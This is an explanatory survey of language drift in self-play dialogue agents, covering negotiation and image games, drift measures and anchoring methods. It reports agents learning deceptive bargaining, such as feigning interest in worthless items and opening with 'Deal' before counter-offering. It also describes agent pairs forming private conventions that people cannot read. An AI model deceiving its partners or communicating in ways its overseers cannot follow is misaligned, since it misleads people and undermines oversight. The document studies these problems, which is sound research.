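# Grounding tasks and supervised training as anchors on word meaning in self-play dialogue agents

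## Why self-play changes what words mean, and how the change is measured

A dialogue agent is a program that exchanges messages in a human language to get something done, such as agreeing on a trade or picking out a photograph. Developers commonly train one in two stages. The agent first imitates recorded human language. In the second stage, called self-play, it practises with other agents, sometimes copies of itself, and learns from whether the task succeeds. During self-play, the agent succeeds more often, but its language deteriorates. Sentences become ungrammatical, or they stay grammatical while their words come to mean something else. Researchers call this movement away from the human language of the first stage "language drift".

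Drift makes it harder for an agent to work with people later, and it means that people cannot tell what two agents are communicating just by reading their messages. Researchers first studied the problem in small neural networks, but Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trace a related drift in the reasoning that large language models write before they answer. Most remedies add an anchor to self-play. An anchor is any training signal that holds messages to human usage, such as a reward for messages that match an image, further training on human dialogues, or training on several tasks at once. Judging these remedies requires knowing what self-play leaves unconstrained.

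### The two training stages

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the simplest setting, which has two players. A speaker observes a situation o and sends a message m. A listener reads only the message and takes an action a. Both then receive the same reward, R(o, a).

In the first stage, the speaker learns from human sentences by minimising cross-entropy. The loss for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the speaker gave it, so every update makes what people wrote more probable. The second stage usually supplies no human sentence. In policy-gradient training, the speaker samples a message, the listener acts on it, and the update raises the log-probability of the sampled words in proportion to the reward, or lowers it if the reward is negative. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou,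 Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses REINFORCE, the basic version of this method. Lu and colleagues instead pass gradients from the listener back into the speaker through a smooth approximation of word choice, and drift still occurs.

Whether the listener is also learning matters a good deal. A joint listener trains with the speaker, while a fixed listener trains beforehand and then stays unchanged.

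### The relabelling argument

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, give a game small enough to work through by hand. The speaker sees a triangle or a square, and the listener has a red button and a blue one. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. The speaker has two messages, "push red" and "push blue". Write S for the speaker's probabilities and L for the listener's. The expected reward is then

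J = Σ p(o) · S(m | o) · L(a | m) · R(o, a),

with the sum running over all situations, messages and actions. The message m occurs in S and in L, but it does not occur in R. Now let the speaker exchange its two messages everywhere, and let the listener exchange its responses to them. Every term of the sum comes back in a different order, and J is what it was. So two strategies earn the maximum reward, and only one of them agrees with English.

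Let x be the probability that the speaker chooses the message an English speaker would choose, and y the probability that the listener interprets it as an English speaker would. If both shapes are equally common and a correct button earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is J = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This equals 1 when both agents follow English (x = y = 1) and also when both reverse it (x = y = 0). It falls to 0 only when one agent follows English and the other reverses it. With ten words for ten things, 3,628,800 one-to-one codes earn the same reward.

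This is an old point in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most conventionalist theories hold that a convention has alternatives that are in some sense equally good. Driving on the right is the standard example, and language is another common candidate. The signalling game goes back to David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) still shapes the philosophical discussion.

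The argument shows only that the reward gives agents no reason to stay with English, not that they will leave it. At x = y = 1, a small departure by either agent lowers the reward, so a pair that began with perfect English would have to pass through lower reward to reach the swapped code. Real pairs begin with imperfect English. Lu and colleagues had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. On BLEU, a 0 to 100 score of word-sequence overlap with a human reference, the two scored 29.39 and 20.12 separately, but the chain from French to German scored only 15.7. Self-play can repair a mismatch by returning the speaker to the right word or by training the listener to act correctly on the wrong one. The second repair, called co-adaptation, is presumably how a pair of translation agents settled on "punk" for "child" in Lee, Cho and Kiela's *Countering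 Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019).

Rewarding good English as well doesn't prevent this, because a fluency score hardly changes if the agents swap "push the red button" and "push the blue button". Lee and colleagues give the example of an intended message about two elephants and a lion, for which "democracy is a political system" would satisfy a fluency constraint. In their larger experiment, a strategy game, Jacob and colleagues let the speaker choose only among 500 instructions that people had written. Every message is therefore grammatical, but the way the speaker uses the messages can still drift.

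Breaking the symmetry in some other way is not enough either. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, study games in which some signals take more energy than others and some meanings come up more often. One code is then better than the rest because it gives low-energy signals to common meanings, but that code has nothing to do with English.

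Anything that ties words to things or to human use does help. If the listener is held at y = 1, the formula becomes J = x, so only the English message is rewarded. An independent model that matches messages to images has a similar effect, as do updates on records of what people said in given situations. Training on several tasks with one shared listener can protect English only by preserving a human reading that the listener already has from the first stage. This is because the total reward over all tasks is again unchanged if every speaker and the listener swap "red" and "blue" together.

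### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three things that can go wrong. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to fetch a red cup from a table.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, as when the speaker sends "cup cup red fetch fetch". Lee and colleagues call this syntactic drift.

In semantic drift, words lose their human meanings. For example, the speaker sends "fetch the blue cup", and the listener brings the red one.

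Pragmatic drift is harder to spot. Suppose a table holds two red cups, one of them chipped. Over many rounds, the speaker comes to send "fetch the red cup" for the chipped one and "fetch the cup that is red" for the other. The listener picks the right cup every time, but a person could only guess. Both sentences are fluent and true, so inspecting them alone won't reveal that the listener interprets them differently from a human.

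Papers differ somewhat in how they use terms for drift. Lu and colleagues call their third kind of drift "functional drift" and give the example of an agent that agrees on one deal and then carries out another.

### What the measures catch and miss

When experimenters invent the language, they can check whether agents use each word correctly. Lu and colleagues did this with objects that had five properties, each with five possible values, and they prescribed a word for every value. After ordinary self-play, the listener recovered more values than the speaker had named correctly, so the agents were communicating some values with the wrong words. English has no such list of prescribed words to check against, so researchers use indirect measures.

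The most familiar measure is BLEU, which compares a message with a sentence that a person wrote for the same situation. This is simple in the translation game, because the data contain an English sentence for every French one. But BLEU compares wording rather than meaning. Suppose the reference is "a man in a red jacket sits on a bench". By the standard formula, which combines matches of one to four words, the false sentence with "blue" for "red" scores about 66. The acceptable paraphrase "someone wearing a red coat is seated on a bench" shares no run of four words with the reference and scores 0. Averaging over a whole test set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues also found that self-play made messages excessively long, which by itself lowers BLEU, and they capped each English message at the length of its French source.

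Likelihood under a language model can be measured without a human reference. A separate model trained on ordinary text assigns each message a probability, which broken grammar lowers sharply, so likelihood measures structural drift reasonably well. It is close to useless for semantic drift, for the reason given in the relabelling argument, and can even be misleading. When Lee and colleagues rewarded likelihood alone, their agents' English was slightly more probable than that of agents with an additional image reward, but further from the human references.

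Lazaridou and colleagues measure meaning by using a captioning model to compute how probable a message is given the image it should describe. Lu and colleagues use retrieval, in which a pretrained model must match the message to the right image from a set of 20, so chance accuracy is one in twenty. Both methods can detect when "red" is used for a blue jacket, provided that the model can tell the difference and the rest of the sentence is not enough to identify the image. Caption probability also falls when the grammar is wrong, so it does not measure meaning alone. Neither method measures whether a message suits the task. "There is a cup" is true of a picture with a cup, but it does not distinguish that picture from the one to be ruled out if both contain cups.

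Researchers can test a convention directly by training several pairs of agents separately, swapping partners and checking whether the agents still succeed. This test is called cross-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that trained together won every time, but they failed entirely with partners from other training runs.

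A low cross-play score is thus good evidence of private conventions, but agents may score high without using English. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope (2021) scrambled the symbols anew in each training episode, and the resulting agents communicated better with strangers although their symbols had never had a human meaning. To test for English, the new partner has to know the human language, which is why Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, test their listeners with an "expert" speaker of the target language.

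Testing with a human listener is the most direct method, and the only one here that fully captures pragmatic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues roughly measure this drift by subtracting the human listener's success rate from the joint listener's, and they found that the joint listener's success did not predict the human's. People also fail on garbled or false messages, so the gap indicates pragmatic drift only where the other two kinds of drift are absent. Human tests are also expensive and somewhat coarse. The team collected 400 judgments per speaker, which gives a standard error of two percentage points at a success rate near 80 per cent. They mixed the outputs of different models within each session because annotators might otherwise have learned one model's habits and started adapting to them.

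### Paired and unpaired human data

Human data can be paired or unpaired, and what an anchor can do with them depends on which they are. Paired data record a situation together with what people said about it, such as an image and its caption, a French sentence and its English translation, or a position in a game and the instruction a player gave. Unpaired data are text alone. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) notes that the corpus for the first stage may be task-related or generic, since it only has to give the agents a reasonable start.

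An agent can use unpaired text to estimate how often people produce a sentence, p(m), but it needs paired data to estimate how often they produce it in a particular situation, p(m | o). Suppose half the cups in a game are red and half are blue. An English speaker says "red" half the time, and so does a speaker that has swapped the two words. Their messages are statistically identical, so telling the speakers apart requires a record of which cup was on the table. Text in general carries some indirect evidence, because "red" often appears near "blood" and "tomatoes", and a speaker that swapped colour words everywhere would produce some odd sentences. A game about cups provides little of this evidence.

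Pairing images with captions does not prevent all drift either. A caption describes one image, but usually does not show how a person would distinguish it from a similar one. Lazaridou and colleagues trained on captions of this kind, which leaves room for pragmatic drift.

### KL divergence in its two directions

Several anchors, and one formal definition of drift, rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is

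KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i)).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, since the average runs over outcomes as P produces them.

Suppose people who see a certain cup say "red" half the time and "crimson" half the time, while the agent says "red" 99% of the time and "crimson" 1%. Then KL(human‖agent) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61, and KL(agent‖human) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. If the agent stops saying "crimson" altogether, KL(human‖agent) becomes infinite, while KL(agent‖human) rises only to 0.69. KL(human‖agent) therefore heavily penalizes losing words that people use, whereas KL(agent‖human) heavily penalizes using words that people hardly ever say. For example, if people say "red" 99% of the time and "blue" 1%, and the agent says each half the time, the two original values are swapped.

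Supervised updates target the first direction, KL(human‖agent), because cross-entropy on human data equals that divergence plus a constant. A KL penalty penalizes an agent for moving its output probabilities away from those of the model it started from. It usually targets the second direction, since training averages it over the agent's own messages. But it uses the starting model as a substitute for people, so the agent is also penalized for moving away from that model's mistakes.

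The measured divergence also depends on whether the distributions are conditional on the situation. If people call a red cup "red" and a blue cup "blue" 99 times in 100, and the agent does the reverse, the divergence for each cup is about 4.5 in either direction. The divergence is zero if all messages are pooled and there are equal numbers of red and blue cups.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(human‖model), averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute the human distribution, so their experiments use legibility instead, measured by how well other language models can guess a model's final answer from part of its written reasoning. When the agents are a speaker and a listener, a divergence between the speaker's messages and human messages does not account for the listener, so it can stay at zero while the listener learns a private meaning for an ordinary sentence.

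## Negotiation agents that alternate self-play with human dialogues

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech made an early attempt to keep agents using English during self-play. They built agents that bargain over small objects, and interrupted self-play at regular intervals to train the learning agent on conversations between people. Later papers cite the study both as a demonstration of language drift and as a success in avoiding it. Deciding between these readings requires some detail about how the agents trained.

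### The game and the human dialogues

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it between them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. They write to each other freely until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the split it thinks they agreed on. If the two entries are compatible, each player scores the value of the items it gets. Otherwise, both score 0. After ten turns, the players may also give up, in which case both score 0.

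The relabelling argument still applies even though each agent both speaks and listens and their interests partly conflict. If both agents swapped the words "hat" and "ball" throughout, every conversation would end in the same deal with the same scores.

Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. They held back 252 scenarios, with 526 dialogues, for testing. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words. People reached agreement in 80.1% of dialogues and scored 6.0 on average. The data are unusually complete because each dialogue is paired with the items and values its writers saw and the deal they entered afterwards, which records how they had understood each other.

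The supervised model is a recurrent neural network. It reads the goals g (the number of each item and its value) and then predicts the dialogue x word by word, including the partner's words. A further component reads the finished dialogue and predicts the deal o. Training minimises

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x_0…x_(t−1), g) − α Σ log p(o_j | x, g),

with α set to 0.5. The first sum trains the agent to write what a person with those goals wrote. The second trains it to interpret a conversation as the people in it did, so human data constrain the agent's listening as well as its speaking.

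### How self-play was run

Both agents start as the trained supervised model. Agent A goes on learning, while agent B stays fixed. In each simulated conversation, A samples a message word by word until it produces an end-of-turn marker, B replies, and they alternate until one of them ends the conversation. Both then output a split, and A receives its score r. Every word that A wrote gets the credit

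R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ),

where μ is the running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. REINFORCE then uses this credit as the reward. A word twenty places before the end gets about 36% of the credit that the last word gets.

The credit applies to both what A proposed and how A phrased it. If a clumsy sentence happens to precede a good deal, training makes the clumsy wording more likely along with the offer, which is one way structural drift can arise.

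After every four reward updates, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on a batch of 16 human examples. The human data had more weight than this four-to-one ratio suggests. A's parameters changed after each conversation, so four reward updates drew on only four conversations, compared with 16 human examples for the one supervised update. The learning rate was five times as high for supervised updates (0.5 against 0.1). The whole phase used 4,086 simulated conversations, and therefore about 1,020 supervised updates and 16,000 human examples, or at least one and a half passes through the training dialogues.

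The team kept B fixed because they had found that updating both agents made them diverge from human language. In Facebook's own account of the work, *Deal or no deal?*, the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". A fixed partner should discourage relabelling, but B learned only from messages that people write, and its response to anything else is unpredictable. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, warn that an agent can earn high rewards with uninterpretable strings that were absent from its partner's training data. Supervised updates counter this by continually pulling A back towards the messages that B can interpret.

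### Scores against the supervised agent and against people

Lewis and colleagues also tested rollouts, a planning method that reranks candidate messages while the agent is in use, without changing its parameters. The agent samples ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the best expected score. The results below give the agent's score first and its opponent's second.

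| Agent | Against the supervised agent | Against people, all dialogues | Against people, agreed deals only | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play with rollouts | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% |

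Self-play raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the supervised agent it had trained with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues present their agents as the first trained end to end with reinforcement learning to outperform supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. For self-play alone, this is true only if dialogues that ended without a deal are excluded, and even then the gain is small.

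The team attributes the lost agreements to the agents' harder bargaining, since people preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in. The simulated partner was more willing to give in. The gap between results with the simulated partner and with humans therefore reflects tactics as well as language, so it can't be used to measure pragmatic drift here.

Perplexity on human text comes closer to measuring language. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so a lower value means that the model assigns higher probability to what people wrote. On the test dialogues it was 5.47 for the supervised agent and 5.86 after self-play. The difference between the logarithms of these values shows that KL(human‖agent) rose by about 0.07 nats per word. Because the model predicts each word from the writer's goals and the dialogue so far, perplexity should detect some semantic drift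 that a plain fluency score would miss.

Still, this direction of the divergence only lightly penalises an agent for adding language that people don't use. Perplexity would have risen by the same amount if the agent had moved nearly 7% of its probability at every word to text that nobody writes. Lewis and colleagues point out that a change of strategy also raises perplexity, because a tougher negotiator predicts different messages.

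A second test ranked each human message among 2,083 candidates by how highly the agent scored it. The average rank was 521.8 for the supervised agent and 517.6 after self-play, so self-play did no damage by this measure. When the agents used rollouts to choose messages by expected reward, the average rank worsened to 844.1 for the supervised agent and 859.8 for the self-play agent. Rollouts therefore moved the agents further from human choices than self-play training did.

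### Changes in behaviour

In dialogues with people, the agent that combined self-play and rollouts averaged 7.2 turns per dialogue, compared with 5.3 for the supervised agent. The self-play agent often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on humans.

Some agents also asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave these up as a supposed concession. In one dialogue, the agent offered a person the ball in return for everything else, including four books that it valued at zero. It then settled for the two hats, which were all it needed for 10 points. Lewis and colleagues call this tactic learned deception. It depends on the partner taking "everything else" in its ordinary sense, so it is not semantic drift. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025)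 makes the same dependence explicit. It measures deception by how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth, using a model of the listener that takes statements at face value.

The agent with self-play and rollouts had another habit that is closer to drift. It would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, so "Deal" no longer signalled acceptance, and people found this frustrating. In the human data, such openings usually come at the end of a dialogue, where partners rarely object, so the agent's model of the conversation predicts that an offer introduced this way will be accepted. Yarats and Lewis looked for this behaviour in their own agents and found it only in those that used rollouts. This suggests that selecting messages by reward can change what a word signals even if the underlying language model stays the same.

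The sentences mostly remained good English, and few people appeared to realise that they were talking to a machine. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of the supervised agent's messages in self-play were copies from the training data, and that the great majority of novel messages were fluent. There is no corresponding figure for the agent after reward training, so the 76% figure does not help to judge self-play.

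### What the study shows about drift

*Deal or No Deal?* does not isolate the effect of the supervised updates. The reported agents had both a fixed partner and supervised updates, and no run used the fixed partner alone. The evidence for drift is a remark that updating both agents led to divergence, without scores or sample messages. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives "i i can i i i everything else" as an example of the kind of message that resulted, which meant roughly that the sender would take three items and leave the rest.

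This explains why the same study is cited for two different points. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites it in the introduction for the finding that self-play can cause divergence from human language, and later for a method that avoids divergence. Both citations are defensible because they refer to different runs, but the study is better evidence for the second point. An agent with both precautions stayed close to human English on the available measures, though the study does not establish how much each precaution contributed.

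Journalists covering the discarded runs wrote that Facebook had shut down its agents in alarm because they had invented a language. According to Kahn, the researchers only adjusted the training, because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and they continued the research.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence about the missing ablation in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They ran the code of Lewis and colleagues on the same game without supervised updates or rollouts. Crowd workers chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. People scored 4.6 and a supervised agent 3.8. After the agent was trained to earn points for itself, it scored 1.7, and the share of its dialogues with people that ended in agreement fell from 70% to 33%. It had learned to pick an offer and repeat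 one sentence, such as "i need the ball."

In the original study, where supervised updates continued, agreement fell only from 76.5% to 67.3%. The comparison suggests that the updates matter a good deal and that a fixed partner is not enough, but it is not controlled, because He and colleagues did not run a matching agent with the updates. The type of reward also mattered. When they rewarded equal outcomes instead of the agent's own points, human-likeness was 3.2 and agreement was 79%, again without supervised updates.

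The relabelling argument predicts a slightly different failure from the one they describe. "i need the ball" is grammatical and may even be true, but people disliked that the agent sent it again and again. The damage went further in a second game, where a buyer and a seller haggled over second-hand goods. An agent that the team had rewarded for long conversations was playing the buyer, yet it told the seller of a fitness tracker that "it's in good condition condition". Here both the grammar and the fit between words and situation suffered.

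Yarats and Lewis come closest to the proper test. On the original game, they compared reward updates alone, reward updates interleaved with supervised ones, and a scheme that applies reward only to the choice of a plan. They plotted the best reward each scheme achieved within a given limit on perplexity. Their written conclusion is that rewarding all parameters produces high scores but poor language, while the plan-only scheme improves scores and keeps the language human-like. That conclusion includes no figure for the benefit of the supervised updates.

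Their human ratings suggest that mixed training did little harm to language quality, whatever caused the rise in perplexity. In 1,415 dialogues, people rated language quality from 1 to 5. A word-by-word agent similar to the one in the 2017 study received 3.56 before reinforcement learning and 3.52 after it, while human partners received 3.85. The agent's negotiation score against people rose from 5.30 to 6.01.

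### Rewarding the plan and leaving the wording alone

The plan-only scheme separates strategy from wording and rewards only the strategy, since reward may damage language by crediting both together. Yarats and Lewis grouped human messages into 50 categories for each pool of items, according to what happened next in the dialogue. Messages that led to similar replies and deals tended to share a category even if their words differed. One network learned to choose a category, which serves as the plan, and another learned to turn the plan into a sentence. Self-play changed only the network that chose plans. The agent's score against people rose from 5.42 to 6.26, while its language rating went from 3.68 to 3.60. Only 1% of its dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for the agent with interleaved updates.

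He et al. made the plans explicit. Hand-written rules convert each incoming message into an outline such as propose(price=150), a learned manager chooses the next outline, and a retrieval system fills in a sentence template taken from human dialogues. Rewarding the manager for the points its agent scored lowered human-likeness on the item game from 3.2 to 2.8, a much smaller drop than the word-level agent suffered. The rate of agreement with human partners still fell from 67% to 38%, because the manager learned to insist on its offer even though its wording came from human dialogues.

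The Diplomacy agent Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, uses a similar division on a larger scale. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they move. A planner selects moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and a language model trained on human players' messages writes text to fit those moves. The researchers trained only the planner through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents.

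Separating tactics from wording has a further advantage over supervised updates on whole dialogues, which pull both towards the human average. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models on successful human negotiation brought their use of eight tactics closer to that of people. This helps if the aim is to imitate people, but it works against a reward for bargaining better than they do. With separate components, reward can change the tactics while the human data still determine the wording.

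The protection is strongest against structural drift, because the part that writes sentences is never trained on reward. It is weaker for meaning. Two agents that learned together could still come to use the plan for "I want the hat" to signal something else, swapping labels as the relabelling argument describes for words, while every sentence stayed fluent. He and colleagues used a fixed partner, which makes this unlikely.

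### The same game with a large language model

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the same game without either of the original precautions. Their main experiments used no human negotiations. In each round, two copies of the current model played 500 games, and the team fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds. The partner therefore changed along with the learner, the arrangement Lewis and colleagues had abandoned.

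The team also varied how closely the players' interests aligned. Each player's reward was its own points plus λ times its partner's points, with λ = 0 for the original game, 1 for full cooperation and −1 for strict competition. In the original game, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with human partners. In the cooperative game, where the maximum is 19, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with human partners. The cooperative score with human partners began to decline before the tenth round.

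Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with people in 13.3% of original games and 32.7% of cooperative ones. After training, those rates rose to 76.5% and 64.0%. Among original games that ended in a deal, scores with people showed no upward trend.

Liao and colleagues tracked several changes in the language, though they did not measure perplexity on human text or ask people to rate it. In the original game, dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank, while in the cooperative game, dialogues grew much longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded. They also had GPT-4 flag messages that misstated the sender's values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an agreement. The share of these messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. This decline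 is evidence against semantic drift of the kind where an agent begins to write "hat" for "ball", because such an agent would constantly misstate its values.

After training, the model reached agreement with copies of itself in 96.4% of original games and 91.0% of cooperative ones, more often than it did with people. Private conventions could explain this gap, but so could human carelessness, since the team saw people not finish reading overly long messages.

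Strict competition produced a clear case of drift. Each player ends the game by submitting a formal proposal, which under the rules lists the items that player will take, but the model learned to list what its opponent should take. Suppose the pool is three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that one gets two books and the ball while the other gets one book and both hats. If both follow the rules, their proposals add up to the pool. If both list the other's share, the proposals are swapped but still add up. If only one player lists the other's share, both proposals contain the same items and the deal fails.

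The check for a valid agreement thus did not depend on the exchange, just as the reward does not in the relabelling argument. Copies of the model agreed with each other more often, but the model did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without agreement. Liao and colleagues attribute this to successful games being rare under strict competition. Because the model had few examples to learn from, a handful of games that succeeded in an odd way could shape how it played in later rounds.

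In another experiment, they first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human games that Lewis and colleagues had collected. This model scored 4.8 with people before any self-play, about the same as the other model after ten rounds. It scored 5.3, 5.7 and 5.5 after one, two and three rounds of self-play. A model that started from GPT-4's dialogues instead scored 4.2 with people before self-play, 4.7 and 5.8 after the first two rounds, and 3.6 after the third, although its score in self-play fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that last round. The drop with people could reflect a convention that only the copies shared, but one run is weak evidence. This experiment used human dialogues only before self-play, not as a continuing anchor during it.

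The team suggests that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself, or that better language models resist drift. Both explanations are plausible, though the inverted proposals show that this resistance has limits. The results establish that human negotiation data are not always necessary. A capable pretrained model can get better at negotiating with people through a short period of self-play if it already succeeds often enough in the intended way.

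More recent work uses related games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, consider negotiations as long as those of Lewis and colleagues too expensive to train on. They use one game with books, hats and balls but no messages, and another in which the players exchange messages about how to split a pile of coins. Ordinary reinforcement learning made their agents greedy in both games. This result concerns the agents' strategy more than their wording.

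## Image-labelling and visual dialogue games

A negotiating agent sees the items as a list of numbers, so it never encounters a hat or a ball outside the dialogue. Games about photographs look more promising because the agents succeed only if their messages carry information about something that a person could also look at. But success doesn't require "dog" to keep meaning dog, since a message can identify a picture without describing it in a way that people would recognise.

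### A reference game with one-word messages

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) built one of the simplest image games. A speaker and a listener see the same two photographs, perhaps a cat and a car, and only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener picks a photograph, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by the object shown, and covered 463 kinds of object. The agents received each photograph only as a list of numbers produced by a pretrained image-recognition network.

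Neither agent knew any language at the start, so there was no human meaning to drift from, and only the image reward constrained the symbols. Every pair succeeded in at least 99% of games, but some speakers with 100 symbols available used only two, which roughly separated living from non-living things. The speaker with the largest vocabulary used 58. To test whether the symbols stood for general categories, the team grouped objects by the symbol the speaker used for them and compared the groups with 20 human categories, such as weapons and mammals. For that speaker, 46% of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, 27 percentage points above chance.

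The team then added supervised training in naming objects. At each step, the speaker either played the game or named the object in a photograph, with equal probability, choosing from 100 object names. Because both tasks used the same layers to encode images, the team hoped that the names would carry over into the game. They largely did. The agents still succeeded every time, the speaker now used 88 symbols, and the match with human categories rose to 70%. Later work tested the same random mixing of tasks on whole sentences.

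In 632 test pairs, the target was an object whose name the speaker had learned. The speaker sent exactly that name in 47% of these pairs, compared with 1% expected by chance. This is a strong effect, since the game gave the speaker no reason to prefer the human name. But the agents also succeeded in the other 53%, when the speaker sent something else. Without the speaker's accuracy on the naming task alone, it is unclear how many of those cases were failures to recognize the object and how many were private uses of a word.

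Lazaridou and colleagues also tested people, using a different set of pictures for the game. The speaker usually lacked a suitable word for these pictures. One of its 100 names appeared in people's descriptions of the pictures in only 8% of the 298 test pairs. Crowd workers saw both pictures and the speaker's word, and chose the picture that seemed more related to it. They found the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team had selected only pairs that the trained listener got right, so its score was 100%. The 32-point gap is large, but it combines pragmatic drift with words that did not fit the pictures.

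In some of the successes, the speaker used a word for something related to its usual meaning. All ten people chose the right picture when it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land. The team compares this to metonymy, in which people name a thing by something associated with it. The comparison is fair, but the game reward does not favour associations that people share over ones they don't. The shared associations probably came from the naming task, since a network that learns to name dolphins from photographs also learns what the water around them looks like.

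### What the symbols referred to

The original paper, which Baroni co-wrote, suggested that the symbols captured general properties of objects even without the naming task. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) helped to overturn this. Agents were trained on photographs of cats and cars without the naming task, then tested with random numbers in place of the images. They still picked the right "image" 95% of the time, when chance was 50%.

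Lazaridou's team also designed a harder version of the game, in which the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier, to encourage general concepts. Agents trained on that version scored 87% on noise. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which noise input was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols seem to have meant something like "the one with more of this feature" rather than naming a category such as "dog".

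The agents' internal representations agreed almost perfectly with each other (a correlation of 0.98) but much less with those of the recognition network (0.33). For the speaker, two photographs of avocados had become dissimilar, while a cabin and a telephone had become nearly identical. The agents had started with pretrained visual vectors, which *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out already encode information about objects, but the game did not reward the agents for preserving that information.

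### Questions and answers about a hidden photograph

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved from single symbols to conversations in English. A questioner receives a one-sentence caption of a photograph that it cannot see. An answerer sees the photograph. They exchange ten questions and answers, and after each round the questioner predicts the list of numbers that a pretrained recognition network would compute from the hidden image. Both agents then receive the reward

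r_t = ‖y − ŷ_(t−1)‖² − ‖y − ŷ_t‖²,

where y is the true list and ŷ_t is the prediction after round t. If a round reduces the squared distance from 10 to 7, both agents earn 3. If it raises the distance from 10 to 12, both lose 2. Over a whole dialogue, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance. The team applied REINFORCE to each round separately, so that a useful question would not share the blame for a bad one.

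The agents first imitated human conversations from VisDial, a dataset in which pairs of crowd workers chatted about 68,000 photographs, with ten questions and answers for each. In the next stage, human data still supervised the first nine rounds of every dialogue, and only the tenth earned a reward. After each pass through the data, one more round switched from supervision to reward, until none was supervised. Lewis and colleagues continued supervised updates throughout self-play, whereas this curriculum removes that anchor by the end.

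#### Without human dialogues

Das and colleagues tested the game without pretraining in a toy world rather than on photographs, where most exchanges would have carried no information about the image. The toy world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. The questioner had to report two of the three attributes and could send only X, Y or Z, while the answerer could send only 1, 2, 3 or 4. Over two rounds, the answerer could give 16 different pairs of answers, too few to identify all 64 objects, so its answers had to depend on the questions.

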